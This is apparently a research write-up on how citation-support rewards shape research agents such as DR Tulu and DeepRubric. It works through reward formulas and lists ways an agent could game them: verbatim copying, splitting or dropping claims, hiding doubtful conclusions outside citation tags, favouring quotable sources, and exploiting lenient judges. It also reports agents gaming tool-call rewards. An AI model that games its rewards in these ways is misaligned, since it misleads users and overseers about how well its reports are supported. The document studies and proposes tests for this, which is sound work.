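In early experiments for *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding correct short answers led models to copy phrases from the source and lose the ability to write at length. They then had the model write a long answer followed by a short one, and rewarded each separately. The long answer was considered useful, and was rewarded, if the model could work out the correct short answer from it without seeing the source. An empty sentence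 or a refusal would normally fail this test, but a copied sentence containing the answer would pass. So would a long answer that added false details, as long as they didn't change the short answer.

Pairs of texts with the same content can teach rewording more directly. To stop models from reproducing passages memorized from their training data, *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) paired each memorized passage with a paraphrase by another language model and used DPO to make the paraphrase more likely. The share of book passages that Llama-3.1-8B reproduced fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, but its success at reciting famous texts on request also fell, from 26.5% to 1.5%.

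They restored this ability in another model by adding a switch. Each training pair came with the instruction "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", and for "Yes" the original passage became the preferred text. When allowed to copy, the model recited 27.5% of the requested texts, nearly the same as the 28.0% before this training. When told not to, it reproduced 7.6% of web passages instead of 19.9%, but it also became worse at following instructions. A similar switch could help a system that has to quote its evidence exactly but state its conclusions in new words. A checker would have to remove paraphrases that the source doesn't support, or the training would reward them too.

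## Predicting and detecting copying in research agents trained on citation support

Pham and colleagues gave their systems the passages along with each question, and plain support rewards led to copying or to short, empty answers. A research agent finds its own passages, so training can also change what it searches for and which sources it cites. Developers now train such agents with rewards for citation support, but none of their reports appears to give a copying rate. Predictions about copying therefore have to be based on how these rewards work and on what similar rewards did to summarizers.

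### How the reward works

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward in enough detail to work through by hand. The agent, also called DR Tulu, has 8 billion parameters. It first learned to search and cite by training on about 16,000 examples, most written by GPT-5, and then trained for 4,000 steps with GRPO. In its reports, a tag around each cited claim identifies a snippet, which is a short extract returned by one of the agent's searches.

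The main reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. Smaller rewards cover format, the number of searches and citations. The program works out the citation reward as follows:

1. It splits the report into claims and notes which snippets each one cites.
2. For a cited claim, a language-model judge reads all the cited snippets together and rates their support as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). This is the claim's recall.
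3. The judge also decides whether the snippets are relevant to the claim. This is the claim's precision, either 1 or 0.
4. For an uncited claim, the judge decides whether it needs a citation. Recall is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, and precision is always 1.
5. Each claim's F1 is 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), or 0 if both are 0.

The whole report then gets

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited snippets that exist

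The last term guards against invented citations, which models without search tools often produce. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, estimated that post-trained models invented citations in about 74% of answers when they had to give sources.

Suppose an agent reports on how the bridge closure will affect commuters. One search returned the sentence about the council's vote, and another returned a survey containing the sentence "about 9,000 people cross the river bridge by bus each weekday". The agent makes four claims.

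| Claim | Cites | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| councillors have agreed to shut the bridge till june | council article | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| some 9,000 bus passengers use it every weekday | bus survey | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| those passengers will need another route until june | both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| the closure will hurt commuters more than shoppers | nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average F1 is 0.67, so the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.80. A report of four sentences copied from its snippets, each with the right citation, gets 1.00.

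Copying isn't the only way to raise the reward. Each of these changes to the four-claim report would also do it:

| Change | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| Split each of the first two claims into two shorter ones | 0.87 |
| Add four copied sentences with citations | 0.90 |
| Leave out the last claim | 0.93 |
| Phrase the last claim so that the judge thinks it needs no citation | 0.95 |
| Leave out the last two claims | 1.00 |

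The reward averages over claims, so adding claims raises it only if they score above the report's current average. For an uncited claim, the judge only checks whether it needs a citation and never compares it with a source, so an agent could put a doubtful conclusion outside the tags. Surplus citations probably don't lower the reward either, because the judge reads a claim's snippets together and one relevant snippet may be enough.

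### What happened to DR Tulu

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision by 25.2 points and its citation recall by 20.0 points on a test of 100 questions about scientific literature. Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped improving and calls to the judge slowed training badly. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped.

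*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for two intermediate versions of the agent, which help show when the gains came.

| Version of DR Tulu | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | not yet used | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| Step 1,000 | off since step 650 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| Step 1,900 | off since step 650 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
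| Step 4,000 (final) | on since step 3,350 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 |

Citation scores made all of their net gain by step 1,000, while the rubric score kept rising. Recall then fell 4.5 points, even though the reward was on again for the last 650 steps. With only 100 questions, changes of a few points could be due to chance.

Shao and colleagues tested what the citation reward contributed by continuing training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. Averaged over four tests, the version with the reward scored 60.6 and the version without it scored 61.2. They conclude that the rubrics drive the gains. But both versions had already trained on the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison shows only that continuing it added little. The paper also gives only overall scores for the two versions. Citation precision and recall make up half of the overall score on the scientific test,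 so a drop in either could have cancelled out a rise in rubric score.

Shao and colleagues anticipate copying. At each step, a language model compares eight answers to the same question and writes new criteria, including negative rubrics that lower the score of answers with a particular fault. They give the example of verbatim copying to maximize citation precision, and say negative rubrics can identify and suppress it.

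However, the paper never measures copying. It measures the effect of negative rubrics only on stray Python code, in a small experiment that trained a model on one question without search tools. Two details of the method might make copying hard to suppress. The judge's prompt includes the question, the answer and the criterion but not the snippets, so the judge can't compare their wording with the answer's. The program also deletes any new criterion on which all eight answers get the same score, so a rubric against copying would disappear once every answer copied.

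Examples printed in the paper suggest that the agent learned to copy before reinforcement learning began. In one of the training examples, a cited claim about AI in education keeps 40 of its snippet's 45 words, all in order, with a coverage of 1.00 and a density of 23.2. In the trained agent's report on corporate social responsibility, a cited claim keeps 19 of its snippet's 26 words in order, with a density of 6.6. Two claims can't establish a rate, but they show that copied text in the trained agent's output is not enough to conclude that the citation reward caused the copying. Researchers also need to compare the trained agent with the version from before reinforcement learning.

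That report also cites the same snippet for the claim that a broad approach to such reporting targets a broader audience. The snippet supports only the claim that the choice of approach depends partly on views about the audience. Unlike the copied claim, the reworded one therefore goes further than its source. The agent puts its more general statements outside the tags and follows them with the cited claims as evidence.

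### A judge that invites copying

Zhu and colleagues' training method, DeepRubric, uses a citation reward adapted from DR Tulu's. The judge's instructions come close to asking for copying. They define a claim as fully supported when most of its information is "supported by or extracted from the snippet", and add that parts of the claim and snippet are "almost identical". A judge that took this wording literally would score an accurate paraphrase lower than a copy. The relevance judge also accepts key points extracted from the snippet.

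The word "most" also allows an invented detail. Pham and colleagues told their judge to reject any statement that adds a detail not in the document, even a plausible one. Small plausible additions were the main error left in the XSum summarizer after training, so this difference could matter a lot.

Other parts of DeepRubric's reward discourage copying and narrow reports. Rubrics make up half of the total reward and citations a fifth. Each question has seven rubric criteria on average, and about 42% are logical criteria, which require comparison, synthesis or other reasoning. The citation component also rewards citing up to six different snippets and spreading citations through the report. It gives less credit for cited claims shorter than four words or 18 characters.

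In a long report, the rubric reward for a conclusion can easily outweigh the penalty for not citing it. Suppose a report makes 40 claims, and one is a conclusion that lacks a needed citation. The missing citation lowers the total reward by 0.2 × 0.6 / 40 = 0.003. If the same conclusion satisfies one of seven equally weighted rubric criteria, it adds 0.5 / 7 = 0.071, more than 20 times as much. The citation reward has more influence when all the answers to a question meet the criteria equally well, because GRPO then has only small differences in reward to learn from.

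Projects differ in how much weight they give citation support. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) combines claim scores and valid citations in the same 0.6 to 0.4 proportion, but this combined score makes up only a tenth of the total reward, while the rubrics make up seven tenths.

### A reward that doesn't depend on wording

Citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) remove the direct advantage of copying. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) designed them in *Chaining the Evidence* for agents that search for short answers to hard questions. Before training, a language model breaks each question into the statements that the evidence has to support. For example, the question "In what year was the engineer born who designed the bridge that the city council closed until June?" contains three statements with blanks: the council closed [bridge] until June, [engineer] designed [bridge],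 and [engineer] was born in [year].

A statement counts only if it passes three checks:

1. The agent's response names everything that belongs in the blanks.
2. The cited pages support the statement with those names filled in.
3. Shared names connect the statement to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

The total reward is then

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × share of statements that pass

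where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program divides the share by the highest share among the answers to that question, so the best-supported correct answer usually gets the full reward.

Copying a sentence doesn't help the agent, because the judge compares the cited pages with a statement fixed by the question, not with the agent's own sentence. Making fewer claims doesn't raise the agent's share either. The program considers at most 20 pages, to stop the agent from citing huge numbers of them.

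Without the third check, agents learned to find names that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with the answer, such as some other bridge that a council had closed until June. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Rewarding supported statements even when the final answer was wrong lowered accuracy more, to 13.3%.

CaRR also made agents use more evidence. On questions that all the versions solved, the larger agent cited 3.8 pages on average before reinforcement learning, 3.5 after training on correct answers alone and 4.3 after training with CaRR. Those pages supported 6.2, 5.3 and 6.6 out of about 10 statements, respectively. A reward for citation support doesn't have to make answers narrower if it fixes in advance what the agent must support.

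Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs questions that state all their requirements. Someone who asks for a report on the effects of a bridge closure, for example, hasn't listed the statements it should contain. DeepRubric comes closer to providing such a list because it gathers the evidence first and derives both the question and the criteria from it. But its citation reward still applies to whatever claims the agent chooses to make.

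### More copying and narrower claims

The following predictions are inferences from summarization and from the formulas above. No one appears to have tested them on an agent.

Research agents trained on citation support should copy more from the passages they cite as training proceeds. A copied claim is unlikely to be marked unsupported or irrelevant, and a judge that favours copied wording will accept it more reliably than an accurate paraphrase. Researchers can test this prediction by measuring how much of each claim's wording matches the cited passage before and after training.

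DR Tulu's training examples suggest that the agent may already copy most of its cited claims, in which case copying might not increase. An agent that draws on many sources also has to write claims that no single passage contains. Stronger models have less to gain from copying, because they make fewer mistakes when they reword. If 97% of the sentences a model writes in its own words are supported, copying from the sources instead could raise that figure by only three points. But a judge that wrongly rejects paraphrases would give even a strong model a reason to copy.

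Claims should also become shorter and narrower. In the worked example, splitting safe claims and dropping doubtful ones both raised the citation reward. An agent might replace "bridge closures reduce trade in nearby streets", which needs several sources, with "one shopkeeper reported lower sales", which needs only one. Average report length would not reveal this change if the agent added more facts to offset the shorter claims.

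DR Tulu's results are evidence against a general loss of content. Its rubric score rose by 11 points during reinforcement learning, and its scores for comprehensiveness and depth on another test rose by 8 and 9 points. Individual claims could still have become narrower. In addition to the claim counts and key facts worth logging for a summarizer, researchers should record the number of words in each claim and have people judge how general it is, since a short claim can be broad.

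The number of searches is a poor measure of breadth. DR Tulu earns a reward for up to three searches and DeepRubric for up to six, whether or not the agent uses the results. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes agents that learned to call tools in ways that raised their reward without basing their answers more firmly on evidence.

### Less synthesis

Comparisons and conclusions should become rarer, because often no passage states them. The judge may rate them partially supported if they have citations and unsupported if they don't. DeepRubric's instructions require citations for comparisons but not for sentences that summarize claims already cited. An agent could therefore learn to restate its findings instead of drawing a conclusion from them.

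The logical criteria in DeepRubric's rubrics should counteract this. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, their agent compared the roles of several firms, while DR Tulu mostly collected facts about each. Both agents were trained with a citation reward, so if the contrast is more than chance, it must come from differences in the rest of their training.

Synthesis could also move from cited claims to uncited sentences, which the reward doesn't check against the sources. Measuring only the text inside the citation tags would make this look like a loss of synthesis and would hide any increase in unsupported conclusions.

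A direct test would use questions that need two sources. For example, the bus survey and the council article together show how many bus passengers the closure affects, but neither shows it alone. People can then judge how many reports reach the right conclusion and cite both sources. Looking only for a statement that relates two sources is too easy a test, because a long list of separate findings could pass with one such sentence. Shao and colleagues use that criterion in their evaluation on genetic variants.

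Two existing measures can help find reports that only appear to combine sources. *Super Research* (2026) penalizes reports that rely on one source throughout. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found that agents often rely on a few sources and repeat their content across several sections in slightly different words. Each repetition would score well on citation support. To detect it, the paper uses a language model to check for overlap between paragraphs.

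### Judges that become less reliable

The judge's scores should rise faster than human ratings, as they did for the XSum summarizer with the strong penalty, because training mainly removes the errors that the judge can detect. Lenient judging instructions make this gap more likely. In DR Tulu's test on genetic variants, the instructions required the judge to accept a claim if the judge was given only a source's title and that title suggested the paper was relevant.

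GPT-4.1-mini judged DR Tulu's answers during training, but Gemini 2.5 Flash measured citation precision and recall on the scientific test, so the citation gains don't depend on the training judge alone. The two models may still share a preference for copied wording, and neither replaces human ratings. The overall reward was also an unreliable guide to quality. A version that skipped the initial training on examples earned more reward than the standard version but did much worse on the tests.

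Zhang and colleagues found that CaRR's judge agreed with human judgements on 95.1% of 164 statements. The statements all came from an agent that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison should be repeated on the trained agent's claims.

A stricter second judge would help find claims to examine. The instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) require separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the wider evidence does. A source that supports only one part of a claim counts as partial support, and other sources can't make up for a bad citation. If the training judge's scores rise while the stricter judge's stay level, the agent has probably learned to exploit the training judge's lenient instructions.

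### A preference for sources that are easy to quote

A summarizer has to work with the article it receives, but an agent can look for sources that make its job easier. Training reinforces the searches that led to a well-rewarded report as well as the report's wording. An encyclopedia entry or abstract states findings in short, complete sentences that a judge can easily match to a claim. A court ruling, a table of figures or a long argument may contain better evidence that is harder to cite. The agent could therefore learn to prefer summaries to the sources they are based on.

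DR Tulu used its paper search for 90% of its tool calls on scientific questions but relied mostly on web search and browsing for general ones. This doesn't show that the agent prefers quotable sources, because scientific questions call for papers. Clearly written sources may also tend to have good evidence, and rubrics that require specific facts could force the agent to use difficult sources.

Researchers could test the prediction by giving an agent pairs of documents that contain the same facts. One would be the original source, with the facts in a table or dense legal prose, and the other would be a plain summary from a less reliable publisher. If the agent cites the summary more often after training than before, and an agent trained without the citation reward shows no such increase, the reward has changed the first agent's choice of sources.

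### A test plan

DeepRubric's training method takes little enough compute to make a proper comparison feasible. Over the first 75 steps, which took about 400 GPU-hours, its citation precision rose from 83.9 to 89.3 and its recall from 61.4 to 72.1. Recall hardly rose after that. Nine runs of this length would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, compared with 27,000 for DR Tulu's final run.

1. **Train three versions from the same starting agent.** The first keeps DeepRubric's full reward. The second drops the claim scores from the beginning of reinforcement learning but keeps the check that citations exist. The third keeps the claim scores but removes "extracted" and "almost identical" from the judge's instructions and tells it to ignore differences in wording. Train each version three times, since two runs with the same reward can also differ.

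2. **Fix the sources.** When Shao and colleagues sent the same 100 queries to Google twice in quick succession, the two sets of top ten results had only 7.7 in common on average. After a week, they had 6.0 in common. A stored collection of documents prevents such differences from affecting the comparison. It should include the paired documents and the questions that need two sources.

3. **Separate the parts of each report.** Analyse cited claims, uncited sentences and text in quotation marks separately, so that openly quoted evidence doesn't count against a careful report.

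4. **Measure overlap with the cited passage.** DR Tulu makes about four tool calls per question, and each search can return ten snippets. Comparing a claim with all of them would produce many chance matches. If a claim cites several passages, match it against each one separately, so that no run of words crosses from one passage into the next. Record overlap with uncited passages as a separate measure, because an agent may copy from one source and cite another.

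5. **Use more than one minimum length for copied runs.** In DR Tulu's 19-word claim about social responsibility, 79% of the words lie in matching runs of at least five words and 47% in runs of at least eight. None lie in runs of 13 or more. Report coverage and density as well, and examine a sample of claims by eye for light rewording.

6. **Estimate chance overlap.** *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) compared AI-written papers with their source papers and also with different papers from the same collection. It ignored word sequences that appeared in the abstract the model had received. For an agent, the second comparison could use an uncited passage on the same topic, after removing near-duplicates of the cited one. Ignore sequences that appear in the user's question.

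7. **Have people check the claims.** They should judge cited claims against the cited passages and uncited ones against everything the agent retrieved, without knowing which version wrote them. Sample copied and reworded claims from the beginning, middle and end of training, then calculate the judge's error rates separately for each group.

8. **Compare versions at the same level of copying.** Prompt the version trained without claim scores to copy different amounts, and use its human-judged support as the control curve. The full reward has made the agent better at writing from sources only if that version lies above the curve and covers as many key points and correct conclusions.

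The number of questions should depend on the smallest effect that matters. If the copied share varies between reports with a standard deviation of 20 points, 200 questions give a standard error of about 2 points for the difference between two trained agents. That is enough to detect a 5-point rise, but the repeated runs are needed to tell whether the reward caused it.

Researchers could run an easier first check on DR Tulu by measuring copying in the version from before reinforcement learning, the two intermediate versions and the final one. If the citation reward encourages copying, the copied share should be higher at step 1,000 than before reinforcement learning. It might then fall by step 1,900, with the reward off, and rise again by step 4,000. Other parts of the training changed the agent over the same period, so this pattern would be suggestive at best. If copying stayed level throughout,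 it could not explain the 25-point gain in citation precision.
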